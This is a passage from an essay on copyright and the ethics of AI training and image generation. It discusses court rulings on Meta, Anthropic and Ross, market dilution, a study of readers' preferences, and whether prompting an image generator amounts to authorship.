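Alsup's comparison is better than it looks in one respect, because schools also operate on an enormous scale. American schools teach tens of millions of children at a time, and universal schooling greatly increased the number of people who could compete with established authors. But it also increased the number of readers. Someone who learns to write well has usually read a lot of books and may go on to buy more. Schooling therefore expands the demand for books along with the supply, whereas a language model adds only to the supply. A model can also produce far more books than a former pupil, who might publish a novel a year if they write quickly.

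Chhabria also addressed the argument by law professors supporting the authors that a model training on a book is like a person reading one. He answered that no one reads the way a language model learns, which is by predicting a word that the training program has removed from a text, correcting itself, and repeating this billions or trillions of times. That is true, but a model that read exactly as people do could flood the market just as much.

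In his other answer, Chhabria counted scale in Meta's favour. A professor who copies a book for a student helps one person, he wrote, while Meta had built a tool that anyone could use to create new things, which made its copying more transformative. He therefore treated scale as a benefit in one answer and a harm in the other. This is consistent, because a tool for millions of people can do a great deal of both, but it means that the size of the user base doesn't settle whether training is right or wrong.

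Meta won the case, although Chhabria thought that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The authors mainly argued that Llama could reproduce their books and that Meta had deprived them of licensing fees. Neither side's expert could get more than fifty words of any of the books out of Llama. Chhabria rejected the second argument as circular, because all unpaid copying deprives the owner of a fee for that use, and counting that fee as harm would decide every case for the owner. The authors presented almost no evidence for the argument he found promising, which concerned the flood of competing works. He stressed that his ruling bound only these thirteen authors and did not mean that Meta's training was lawful.

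### Five pupils and a million users

A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of teaching could differ. Suppose a hundred illustrators in a city each offer a hundred pictures for sale every year. One of them trains five pupils, who eventually offer forty pictures a year each in her manner, adding 200 to the original 10,000. If buyers look through the pictures at random, about 98 per cent of those they see will still be by the original illustrators.

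Now suppose that a company trains a model on the same illustrators' work, and a million people use it. Most of them make pictures for fun, but one in a hundred offers a hundred pictures for sale:

10,000 sellers × 100 pictures = 1,000,000 new pictures

The original illustrators' share of what buyers see falls to 10,000 in 1,010,000, about 1 per cent. The pupils and the model affect the illustrators in the same sort of way, but the pupils' effect is barely noticeable and the model's is ruinous. Someone who wants one picture for her wall gains only a little from more choice and perhaps a lower price, so in this part of the market the harm has grown much faster than the benefit.

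The numbers are invented, and the assumption of random browsing matters a great deal, since buyers who search for an illustrator by name will still find her. The other 990,000 users' enjoyment of making pictures also deserves some weight, and those who would never have commissioned a picture take no work from anybody. Counting generated pictures therefore exaggerates the harm, and we need to know how many of them replace a sale.

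Price is another difference. A pupil who lives on forty pictures a year has to charge enough for each to pay the rent, so he cannot undercut his master by much for long. A user who makes a picture in a few seconds has no such limit. The master could also limit herself to five pupils if she worried about competition.

Speed matters separately from quantity. Human teaching could also produce a million imitators. If a master trained five pupils and each pupil trained five more, the ninth generation would have nearly two million people (5⁹ = 1,953,125). At ten years per generation, this would take ninety years, and illustrators would have time to raise their children for other trades. ChatGPT reached a million users within a week of its release in 2022. A sudden loss of income is worse than the same loss spread over decades, because learning a new trade still takes years.

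### Market dilution

Lawyers call this kind of harm market dilution, in which a flood of competing works damages the market for a work they do not copy. The U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, supported the idea in May 2025 in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft report on training. The Office argued that the speed and scale of generation create a serious risk of dilution. It reasoned that if thousands of generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written novels used to train the model, and will have more trouble finding them. Where streaming services divide a fixed pool of royalties among all the songs people play, generated songs also reduce what musicians receive.

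The Copyright Office illustrates the last point with the case of an American musician whom prosecutors accused of collecting more than $10 million by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. The case is weak evidence of how ordinary users affect the market, because the fraud needed fake listeners as well as cheaply made songs.

The Office also rejects the analogy with human learning. It says learning has never excused all copying. A student cannot copy every book in the library for her own education, and has to buy or borrow them. Like Atkinson's argument about pirated books, this gives little help to an illustrator whose pictures anyone may look at. The Office adds that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read or see, filtered through their own personalities and memories, while training involves perfect copies and produces a model that creates at "superhuman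 speed and scale". Perfect copies exist mainly in the training files, not in the finished model, so the point about speed and scale is stronger. The Office takes that point from law professor Robert Brauneis, who argues that copyright law was designed around human limitations that training overcomes.

The draft's legal standing is uncertain. According to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025), the Office had not issued a final version by July 2025, after the Trump administration fired Carla Hayden, head of the Library of Congress, which includes the Office. Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training* objects that the statements about dilution and stylistic imitation appear in neither controlling case law nor the Copyright Act. The Office calls the dilution theory "uncharted territory".

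AI companies and some authors' groups had already objected to this broad view of market harm in their comments to the Copyright Office. Meta argued that the law concerns substitutes for a particular work, and does not penalise someone merely for entering the market for works of the same type. The Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour wide access to their work, said it could not think of a fair use case that had taken this view. Scenario, which makes an image generator, warned that accepting the theory could effectively ban the technology.

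Chhabria answered versions of all three objections. He wrote that a reader who buys a generated romance novel instead of a human one has made a substitution, even if neither book copies the other. Earlier courts could ignore this effect because they were comparing one work with another, and a single vaguely similar novel takes few sales. No earlier technology could generate millions of competitors. A ruling against the companies would not ban anything either, since they could usually pay for a licence. Meta expected its generative AI to earn between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, and Chhabria thought it ridiculous to suggest that having to pay would stop the technology.

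However, dilution is not wrong in itself, even on this theory. If a thousand people read Barbara Cartland and then write romance novels, they compete with her without infringing her copyright. The legal complaint requires both dilution and an act of copying that helped to cause it, and the moral complaint seems to require the same. A company that flooded the market with pictures without using anybody's work might do illustrators great harm, but they could not say that it had used their own work to harm them.

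Chhabria expected dilution to affect some people more than others. He thought generated books would probably take few sales from Agatha Christie but could prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He expected greater harm where buyers care less about who made the work, as with gardening books and news reports. He also suggested that a model that can produce high-quality images at will might greatly affect the market for images. On this view, an artist who draws spot illustrations for magazines has more to fear than a painter whose collectors want her paintings in particular.

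### What readers preferred

The case against Meta produced little evidence that the flood of AI-generated work is displacing artists. Meta's expert reported that the release of Llama 3 in April 2024 had no discernible effect on sales of the plaintiffs' books, or of other books in the training data. But the expert looked only at the period soon after the release, and at a single family of models. Most of the plaintiffs were also well known, so by Chhabria's reasoning they were among the least likely to lose sales. The plaintiffs' expert cited reports that AI-generated books were "flooding Amazon", but didn't show that those books competed with the ones the plaintiffs had written.

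A later experiment tested whether readers like the substitute, which is one necessary condition for displacement. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers imitated the styles of fifty prize-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang, and produced three passages of up to 450 words for each author. They received twenty sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what should happen in the passage. They earned $75 a passage and had no time limit.

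The researchers gave the same instructions to three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of thirty living authors, making a separate model for each author. They left out the passages that the writers were imitating, and checked that the models did not reproduce the authors' text.

The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited online then compared pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own passages. Both groups chose which passage was better written and which came closer to the author's style. The table shows odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means that the judges favoured the model and below 1 that they favoured the human.

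| Readers | Question | Models with instructions only | Models fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Trained writers | Better written | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers | Better written | 1.82 | 5.42 |

Odds ratios can make a preference seem more lopsided than it was. The trained writers' odds ratios of 8.16 and 1.87 correspond to choosing the fine-tuned model's passage about 74 and 58 per cent of the time. For general readers, the figures are 80 and 70 per cent. Even so, fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' judgement on both questions. Detection software flagged 97 per cent of the passages that models wrote from instructions alone, but only 3 per cent of those from the fine-tuned models.

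The difference in cost was much larger than the difference in preference. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, cost a median of $81. The writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for as many words. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the $81 buys only raw text, which a person would still have to steer and edit into a publishable book.

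The experiment is good evidence that a model can imitate a writer better than skilled human imitators can. It does not show that readers would prefer the model to Atwood, because the researchers never asked them to choose between her passage and the model's. It also didn't test what readers would buy. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that readers might have chosen differently if they had known which passages were generated, though a low enough price might still persuade them to choose the generated work. Style and quality in a short passage are also only part of what makes a novel good, and general readers agreed with one another very little. But all three models are well out of date, so newer ones would probably do better.

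The results also cast doubt on the usual assumption that only large companies do harm on a large scale. Each specialised model needed one author's books, which the researchers had bought, and a small sum of money. Models trained on authors with more published words did not produce better imitations. So the hobbyist with thirty drawings may do harm even though his project is small. If he puts his model online, others can produce as many imitations as they like, all of one person's work. He also depends on a company's scale, since he starts from a large model it trained on a vast collection.

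### What is lawful and what is right

In the Californian case against Anthropic, Alsup held that training on the books was fair use and that the company could lawfully scan the printed books it had bought, but he did not excuse the more than seven million copies it had downloaded from pirate libraries and kept. According to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, the parties settled in August 2025 for around $1.5 billion, which covers only past liability for the pirated works. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the settlement's approval to July 2026.

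Anthropic's large payment to authors was for how it had obtained their books, not for what Claude learned from them. If it had bought every book second-hand, it would have owed the authors nothing, and the resulting model could have competed with them just as effectively. Buying a used copy is certainly better than taking a pirated one, but it makes no difference to an author who is troubled by the flood of competing books.

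An appeals court has since ruled on AI training in a rather different case. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search tool using material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of a court decision's legal points in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. The ABA Journal reported that the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found in February 2025 that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

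Commentators disagree about how much the ruling affects image generators. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, treats it as a warning to the whole industry. Mills claims that the court ruled out fair use wherever a market for licensing training data exists or is emerging. Such a sweeping rule would contradict both Californian judges, who held that authors have no right to that market. But Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* suggests that the Third Circuit judges took a narrower view of the dispute. Ross's tool was not generative and only found existing court decisions. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was wrong to treat the headnotes as copyrightable.

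The Ross case matters to the argument about scale because it involved so little copying, a couple of thousand summaries compared with seven million books. Ross lost after using a competitor's material to build a rival service, and the case would look much the same if Ross had used a photocopier and a filing cabinet. The Sandri brothers, who sold Raimondi's copies of Dürer in Venice, were in a similar business.

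These three American rulings concern text, and a court could reach different conclusions about pictures or music. A Munich court has already ruled against the music generator Suno over particular songs. But even settled law would not answer the moral question, because copyright law and ethics deal with different questions. The main worry in American law is that copying will weaken the incentive to create. An illustrator who would keep drawing without pay has lost none of that incentive, yet it may be unfair for others to grow rich from her work while she can no longer live on it.

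Judges may also set aside facts that matter morally. Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences, but the company gave up on licensing after confirming that a pirate library already had most of the books that certain publishers could have licensed to it. Chhabria doubted that a copier's bad faith should count for much in deciding fair use, because the rule is about whether a use serves the public, not about the user's morals. That may be sensible in copyright law, but it would be strange to judge whether Meta treated the authors decently without taking into account that it had considered paying them and then got their books for free.

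### The weavers

People who think artists are exaggerating often mention the handloom weavers. By common estimates, Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 100,000 twenty years later. The number of cotton handloom weavers fell from around 240,000 in the 1820s to fewer than 50,000 in 1850. Buyers everywhere got cheaper cloth, while a single trade bore most of the losses. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator suffers the same kind of harm, probably as part of a much smaller group.

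The weavers' pay had begun to fall before most factories had power looms, partly because plain weaving was easy to learn and tens of thousands of people took it up. Human competitors can therefore also ruin the market for one another's work, but hardly anyone would say that each new weaver wronged the others. The weavers had a better complaint against Parliament, which refused to set a minimum wage for them in 1808. Severe harm can give people a claim to help from a society that has benefited from cheaper goods, even if no competitor has wronged them. Shoemaker's call for more public funding for the arts rests on a similar idea.

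The illustrators have one complaint that the weavers did not. Shoemaker notes that power looms used nothing that belonged to the weavers, whereas image generators depend on pictures, many of them from the people who now compete with the generators. Chhabria's approach to dilution offers a way to measure how much this matters. He said the right comparison is with a world in which developers had not trained language models on copyrighted books, rather than a world without language models.

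Suppose, again with invented numbers, that illustrators lose 40 per cent of their income to a generator trained on their work. Suppose they would have lost 25 per cent to one trained only on photographs, paintings out of copyright and pictures whose owners had agreed to their use. They lose the 25 per cent to competition from a machine, as weavers did to looms. They lose the other 15 per cent because their own pictures improved their competitor. A master who trains five pupils also improves her competitors, but she chooses to, and in return they pay her or work for her.

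This second loss also has a precedent, since Raimondi competed with Dürer by using Dürer's designs. So neither loss is new, although a generator may cause both for far more artists than Raimondi could. Nobody has measured how large the second loss is for image generators. Chhabria thought it was probably substantial for books, because training on them makes language models better at writing long texts. If a developer could make an equally good generator without using any living illustrator's work, the second loss would disappear, and illustrators would be in the same position as the weavers.

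## Is an image generator a tool like a camera or a power saw?

An illustrator who has lost commissions to image generators may blame the people who use them as well as the companies that build them. Users reply that a generator is a tool, and that artists have always been free to choose their tools. They often cite the history of photography, because critics once dismissed cameras in much the same words as they now dismiss image generators.

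### The camera's critics

The poet Charles Baudelaire attacked photography in his review of the Paris Salon of 1859, when the medium was about twenty years old. That year, photographers exhibited in the same building as the painters for the first time. He called photography a refuge for failed painters who were too lazy or untalented to finish their studies. He thought photographers could record ruins and manuscripts, as a secretary might, but should keep away from anything that depended on imagination. He nevertheless sat for Nadar and Étienne Carjat, two of the best portrait photographers in Paris.

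In 1862 Ingres and other French painters signed a protest after a Paris court accepted that photographs could be art. The photographers Mayer and Pierson had sued competitors for copying their portraits of foreign statesmen, and the law protected the portraits only if they were works of art. The protesters described photography as a series of manual operations that took some skill but whose results could never rival works of intelligence and study.

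In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), a printing company that had copied Napoleon Sarony's studio portrait of Oscar Wilde argued before the United States Supreme Court that a photograph was a mechanical reproduction with no author. The justices ruled for Sarony because of what he had done before the exposure. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that he had posed Wilde, arranged the costume, draperies, light and shade, and evoked the expression he wanted. The justices did not decide whether an ordinary photograph would qualify for copyright. In 2008 Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, read the ruling as protecting a photograph only to the extent that it reflects the photographer's decisions on matters such as pose, lighting and background.

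Baudelaire and Ingres judged the camera and ignored what the photographer did with it, and anyone who dismisses a generated picture merely because a machine was involved repeats their mistake. But their mistake doesn't show that today's critics are wrong. We remember the critics of photography because photography became an art. If somebody once denied that pressing the button on a photocopier makes a person an artist, the remark has been forgotten because it was correct. To find out whether today's critics are right, we have to ask, as the justices did for Sarony, which features of the picture came from the person.

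A camera and an image generator also differ in where the features that the person didn't choose come from. Sarony didn't design Wilde's face, but he could look at Wilde and move him before taking the photograph. In a generated picture, whatever the user leaves open depends on random noise and on patterns from other people's pictures, and the user can't inspect either beforehand.

### Risk and certainty

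The power saw looks like an even better comparison for users, since nobody doubts that a carpenter who uses one has built the table. In *The Nature and Art of Workmanship* (1968), the furniture designer David Pye distinguished the workmanship of risk from the workmanship of certainty. In the workmanship of risk, the quality of the result depends on the maker's judgement, dexterity and care throughout the work. In the workmanship of certainty, the maker has fixed the quality before producing anything for sale. Writing with a pen is an example of the first, because any stroke can spoil a word. Printing is an example of the second, because once the type is set, every page comes out the same. Typing falls in between, because a typist can ruin a page in many ways but can't make an *n* look like a *u*.

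Pye thought it irrelevant whether a tool ran on muscle or electricity, so a tool's place on his scale from risk to certainty doesn't depend on how modern it is. A carpenter who cuts a curve freehand takes much the same risk with a hand saw as with a power saw, though the power saw can ruin the wood faster. With a fence to guide the board, either saw will cut a nearly certain straight line. A computer-controlled router, which cuts along a path stored in a file, is close to pure certainty. The skill went into making the file, which the operator may have drawn or bought.

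A camera combines the two. The lens and film (or sensor) record whatever is in front of them very reliably, but a street photographer can still miss the moment. In the studio, Sarony could remove most of the risk before he started.

An image generator doesn't fit anywhere on this scale if the user only types a prompt. With the same prompt, settings and starting noise, a program can usually make the same picture again, so the result is fixed beforehand, as with the router. But nobody chose that result, and the user doesn't know what it is until it appears. A careful user may also get a bad picture, and a careless user a good one, so the outcome doesn't depend on dexterity as it does with the saw. In this respect, typing a prompt is more like rolling dice than sawing, although a good prompt improves the odds.

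Pye believed that people could do good work by either method, and his distinction is not a moral one. A potter who pours clay into a mould, for example, wrongs nobody. The scale helps us decide how far the user made the picture, which matters if the user claims to have made it.

### How much the user decides

In 2022 people typically used Midjourney by typing a prompt and choosing from four results. The U.S. Copyright Office has collected examples of results that followed the prompt loosely. One user asked for a happy white bunny with low ears and a rainbow background. Several of the bunnies had upright ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve pitchers that differed in shape, shade of green and the colour of the owl's eyes. Midjourney warned users in its instructions that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably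 produce a cake, and that the software would randomise anything they left out.

In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025), the U.S. Copyright Office accepted that people who use AI to assist their own creativity keep their copyright in the result. But it concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone did not give users enough control over the expressive parts of a picture. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) explains that the Office regarded prompts as instructions that convey ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and took the unpredictable results as evidence that users lacked control. In one of the Office's examples, a user who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare gets one, but hasn't chosen the rhymes, the structure or the words of any line.

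Unpredictability can't be the whole reason, because photographers are often surprised by what they catch. The Office's better point is that the user leaves so much open. A photographer may fail to notice a bird in the corner of a picture she otherwise planned, whereas the person who asked for an owl pitcher left open the pitcher's shape and colour, the angle and the light.

Repeated editing changes this a good deal. The Office's lawyers expressly set aside the models, released from early 2025, that let users revise a picture step by step in plain English. Willison, who asked only for a raccoon scientist, could then have asked for a raincoat instead of the lab coat and for the mug to be removed. Somebody who does this is correcting a picture she can already see, much as a painter repaints a hand she dislikes. This works only if the software leaves the rest of the picture alone. If correcting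 the hand also changes the face, she is back to choosing among results she can't predict. OpenAI and Ideogram both advertise progress on this problem, so the Office's conclusion of January 2025 may already be out of date for the most patient users, though it still applies to people who type a sentence and keep the result.

Reference images let users decide things that words describe badly. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and told an AI program to render the photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Copyright Office refused to register the result, and Sahni sued in May 2026. IP & Media Law Updates points out that it's hard to say which part of the image he should give up his claim to, since he took the photograph and chose the style. He seems to be responsible for the composition. But if he had given a painter the same photograph and instruction, we would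 credit him with the photograph and the painter with the brushwork.

Some artists train models on their own work. For *Fall of the House of Usher* (2017), the British artist Anna Ridler made ink drawings from stills of a 1929 silent film, trained a model on them and used it to generate an animation. The animation's look came from her hand in a way that no prompt could have achieved. But training on one's own drawings mainly determines where a picture's features come from, and the user may still be unable to foresee how any particular picture will turn out. If the hobbyist who trains on thirty drawings by a living illustrator used his own drawings instead, her complaint would no longer apply, but he would have no more control over the next picture. And if he started from a company's large model, as hobbyists nearly always do, the new picture would still depend on millions of images made by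 other people.

### *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*

The best-documented attempt to claim copyright in a picture generated from prompts is Jason Allen's. His entry won first place and $300 in the Colorado State Fair's digital art category. He told the Copyright Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced four pictures each time. He eventually chose one, generated four variations of it and chose again. Then he enlarged the picture, corrected details in Photoshop and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI.

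On 21 September 2022 Allen applied to register the picture with himself as sole author, without mentioning AI. The Office learned that he had used Midjourney because the picture had become national news. When an examiner asked for the prompts, Allen refused and described them only in general terms, such as the type of scene, tone, composition and era. He later wrote that revealing them could be like explaining a magic trick, which seems less impressive once people know how it works.

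The Office's examiner agreed that Allen had added creative work of his own and offered to register that work if he disclaimed what Midjourney had generated. In February 2023 the Office similarly registered Kristina Kashtanova's text and arrangement of the pictures in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not the pictures themselves. Allen wanted the whole image registered. He lost two requests for reconsideration and sued in September 2024.

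Allen argues, as Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports, that he used AI as other people use cameras. He also accuses the Copyright Office of a double standard, since photographers get copyright even when luck plays a part. He relies partly on a 1951 decision about engravings of old paintings, in which the judge remarked that if a clap of thunder startled a copyist and the slip made an interesting variation, the copyist could adopt it as his own. The Office answers that the slip would still have come from the copyist's hand, whereas Allen wants to adopt Midjourney's output. The Office has the stronger argument here, and even Allen concedes that picking up one shell on a beach may not make it yours.

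Allen's 624 attempts were an impressive amount of work, but they show less control than one might expect from so many. Each attempt produced four pictures, so he chose one of 2,496. That choice conveys about as much as answering eleven yes-or-no questions, since eleven answers can distinguish 2¹¹ = 2,048 possibilities. The Office's lawyers add that the record contains no evidence that Midjourney used the first 623 prompts when it processed the last. Photographers select too, and a wedding photographer who picks one of two thousand frames conveys about as little by that choice, but the photographer also pointed the camera for every frame. Allen presumably got better at wording his prompts. His best evidence would have been a comparison of his early and late prompts with the pictures they produced, which might have shown this improvement, but he kept the prompts secret.

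Effort is a poor measure of authorship. WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026) describes a dispute over Tung Tung Sahur, a wooden drum with a face, human limbs and a baseball bat. A young Indonesian, Fernanda Bagas Indrastata, made the character in 15 minutes with seven prompts, and the company behind a hit video game asked an American court to declare that nobody owned it. A lawyer for the creator's side said that a drawing he made in 30 seconds could be copyrightable. He is right, but his drawing would qualify because he drew every line. Seven prompts might involve more thought than a quick drawing and still leave more of the picture to the software.

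Allen's case may become the first to settle how much direction a person has to give. According to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, Allen asked the court in August 2025 to rule in his favor without a trial, and the Copyright Office asked for such a ruling in its own favor in January 2026. The case was still pending when Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* appeared on 28 May 2026.

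Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, instead named his software, the Creativity Machine, as sole author of a picture and claimed no creative contribution himself. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, decided in March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington held that an author must be a human being. The judges relied partly on provisions of the Copyright Act that make sense only for people, such as those that refer to the author's death, widow and grandchildren. So if the Copyright Office is right about Allen, nobody is the author of most of his picture. The judges left open how much a person who uses AI must contribute to be an author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

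### Clients and artists

The Office compares Allen to an art collector who gives a painter general directions, looks at several attempts and accepts one. The collector does not become the author, however many attempts he turns down. American judges had applied the same reasoning to human clients long before image generators existed. They refused to treat a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do as an author of the software, or a builder who gave a draftsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings as an author of the drawings. But in 1991 an appeals court held that a man who had assembled a set of maps could be the author of the combined version that a printing firm prepared, because he had directed the work in detail and the printers had only to transcribe it.

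These cases differ in how much the other party has to decide, from almost nothing for a secretary taking dictation to nearly everything for a portrait painter. Typing a one-sentence prompt is therefore very much like commissioning a portrait, but the analogy fits less and less as the user sketches the layout, supplies photographs and corrects the figures one by one.

Photographers don't always meet this standard. Allen cites a law review article claiming that Sarony left the staging and the camera to assistants. The Office calls this irrelevant because the justices did not consider it, which is a fair answer in court. But if the claim is true, Sarony looks rather like a client too, and we are confident that he made the portrait partly because we don't ask who did what.

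The art world also credits people who only give instructions. From 1968 onwards, the American artist Sol LeWitt wrote directions for wall drawings that other people drew, and museums list the drawings as his. This is probably the best precedent for users who work only in words, but LeWitt presented the instructions as the work, so anybody could compare them with the wall and see what the assistants had decided. A user who followed his example would publish the prompt, whereas Allen wanted credit for the picture and kept his prompts private.

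Renaissance masters put their names on panels that assistants had largely painted, but they had usually trained those assistants and could take over the painting at any point. Few people who use an image generator have trained it, and most could not take over and make the image themselves.

Comparing prompting to commissioning a painting is misleading in one respect, because a client deals with a painter who can refuse, ask for more money, or sign the canvas, and someone writing a prompt does not. The comparison does show how little some users contribute to an image, but it is a poor description of where the rest comes from.

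### An agent or a tool?

Philosophers debated a similar question in 2025 in the journal *Contemporary Aesthetics*. In *An Agent or a Tool?*, Holtgrave observes that critics often treat AI as an agent, something that acts in its own right, while denying that it has what an agent needs. The singer Nick Cave, for example, complained that ChatGPT could not write a genuine song, because songs come out of suffering and data doesn't suffer. Holtgrave thinks we should stop looking for an agent inside the software.

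Holtgrave imagines a painter who buys a robot. At first the robot follows simple orders well but botches complicated ones. With practice, the painter learns how to word her orders and what to expect, until the results match her intentions. A visitor watching them may say that the robot painted the picture, but to the painter that is like saying the brush painted it. Holtgrave concludes that people attribute agency to a device mainly when they don't know how to use it, though a bad result from misuse isn't evidence that the device has intentions.

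He answers two objections. The first is that we don't understand what goes on inside a generator, but few photographers know the physics of their cameras, and they learn what a camera can do by using it. The second is that a generator gives different results for the same prompt, but people can deliberately use chance, as the Dada artists did. He borrows the philosopher Martin Heidegger's idea that a thing is a tool because of its place among other tools and purposes. A hammer is for driving nails, nails are for joining boards, and boards are for walls. No one can learn what a hammer is for by looking at it on its own, or what a generator is for by looking at its inner workings.

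This is a persuasive argument that the generator isn't a second artist, but it doesn't show that the user is an artist. Someone who rolls a six is the only agent involved, but didn't make the six come up. Holtgrave's painter deserves credit because she has learned to get what she intends, and it's unclear how many generator users have learned to do the same. He also says that one line of a prompt is to a finished song what one brushstroke is to a painting, so his defence hardly covers someone who types one line and stops.

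Holtgrave's test has a further difficulty, because skilled foremen can predict what experienced workers will do, yet those workers are still agents. He accepts that a labourer on a building site can be both an agent and a tool. He adds that it would be implausible to explain a failed building by the managers' lack of practical knowledge, which is odd, since managers who don't understand the job are a familiar cause of failed buildings. Predictability therefore can't separate tools from agents. The labourer more likely differs from the robot because he has purposes of his own.

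Gal, in *Is Generative AI in Aesthetics Really New?*, gives a reason to worry less about the user's lack of a plan. She argues that objects have always acquired uses that their designers never planned. Children sit on stairs, and according to one study only one paperclip in ten ever held papers together. She regards generated pictures as another case of people seeing something new in existing things and reusing them. She is right that artists rarely plan everything. But a child who sits on a staircase has found a use for it without building it, and finding a good picture among thousands is more like finding that use than like building the stairs.

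### Can a defender hold both analogies?

Defenders of image generators often compare them to both art students and tools, but the two analogies conflict. If a model learned to draw as a student does, then a person who asks it for a picture is like a client who commissions an illustrator, and deserves about as much credit. If the model is a tool like a saw, nobody learned to draw, so the freedom students have to copy doesn't apply to the company that copied a huge number of pictures to make it.

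An image generator could be both a learner and a tool, as a sheepdog is. But a defender who combines the two descriptions weakens both. People at sheepdog trials admire the handler for handling the dog, not for running round the sheep himself. And a shepherd who had trained his dog on a neighbour's flock without asking could not excuse himself by pointing out that children may watch sheep for free. However well the dog had learned, he would have to argue that the neighbour had lost nothing or had no right to object.

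A more careful defender could say that "learning" only means extracting general patterns, which a tool can do as well as a person. Shoemaker's visitor to the Louvre does something similar by recording the typical measurements of sculptures in a notebook, which has no mind. This argument is consistent, but it no longer compares the generator to a student. Several of the best reasons for letting students learn freely, such as freedom of thought and the permission that artists give one another by custom, apply only to people. The defender would have to rely on the claim that nobody owns patterns, and defend it for a company and its product, without the sympathy we feel for a child drawing in a museum.

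Calling the generator a tool also raises the question of how its maker got it to work. Woodworkers often use jigs, guides that hold a saw or drill in the right place, and a good jig lets a beginner cut a joint that would otherwise take years of practice. The beginner borrows the skill of whoever designed the jig, normally after paying for it. People who use a generator borrow far more skill, and much of it came from illustrators whom nobody paid. The user may not be to blame for this. Who is responsible for a harmful picture and what users should tell their audience are separate questions, and the word "tool" doesn't settle them either.

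The Copyright Office likens the generator to a commissioned artist when it discusses prompts, but rejects the comparison with human learning when it discusses training. These positions are consistent because software can determine the details of a picture without being a person, just as wind shapes a dune. Critics can therefore use the commission analogy to show only that the user didn't make those details, not that somebody else did and deserves the credit. The user who put Greg Rutkowski's name in a prompt to get a better picture of a dragon is an exception, because part of what that user received does come from an identifiable artist. That user is much like a client, except that Rutkowski never accepted the commission or charged for it.

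## Who is to blame when the output does harm?

If an image generator is only a tool, its user seems to be responsible for whatever it produces, as a forger is for a forged painting. In July 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI took this view in a lawsuit, calling its chatbot Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026). The view is right that the software isn't to blame, since it has no reasons for what it produces and can't be ashamed of it. But it overlooks the possibility that the toolmaker is to blame as well as the user, or that nobody is.

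### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or could have found out, what they were doing and where it might lead. Aristotle excused people who acted under force or in ignorance, but not people whose ignorance was their own fault, such as drunks.

A forger with a brush meets both conditions. He places every stroke, and he has studied the painter whose signature he adds.

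Suppose a carpenter's saw has a badly cast guard, which cracks and injures a colleague. The carpenter was holding the saw, but he couldn't have stopped the guard from breaking and had no reason to expect it. If he had noticed a crack on Monday and kept using the saw until Friday, he would deserve a good deal of blame.

Unlike a forger, someone using an image generator can have the excuse that they didn't know the work they copied. Suppose a café owner asks for a picture of a lighthouse in a storm and prints the result on a poster, and it turns out to be almost identical to a photograph she has never seen. She controlled the request and the decision to print, but not the features that make the picture a copy. Looking harder at it wouldn't have helped, because people can only recognise a copy of something they know.

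The café owner's ignorance also seems reasonable. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* recovered only about a hundred near-copies from Stable Diffusion, so she had little reason to suspect this one. A publisher choosing a cover for 100,000 books should probably run the picture through an image search first, and so should anyone who put a photographer's name in the prompt. Once the photographer writes to the café owner, she knows about the copy and controls whether the poster stays up, so she is to blame if she leaves it there.

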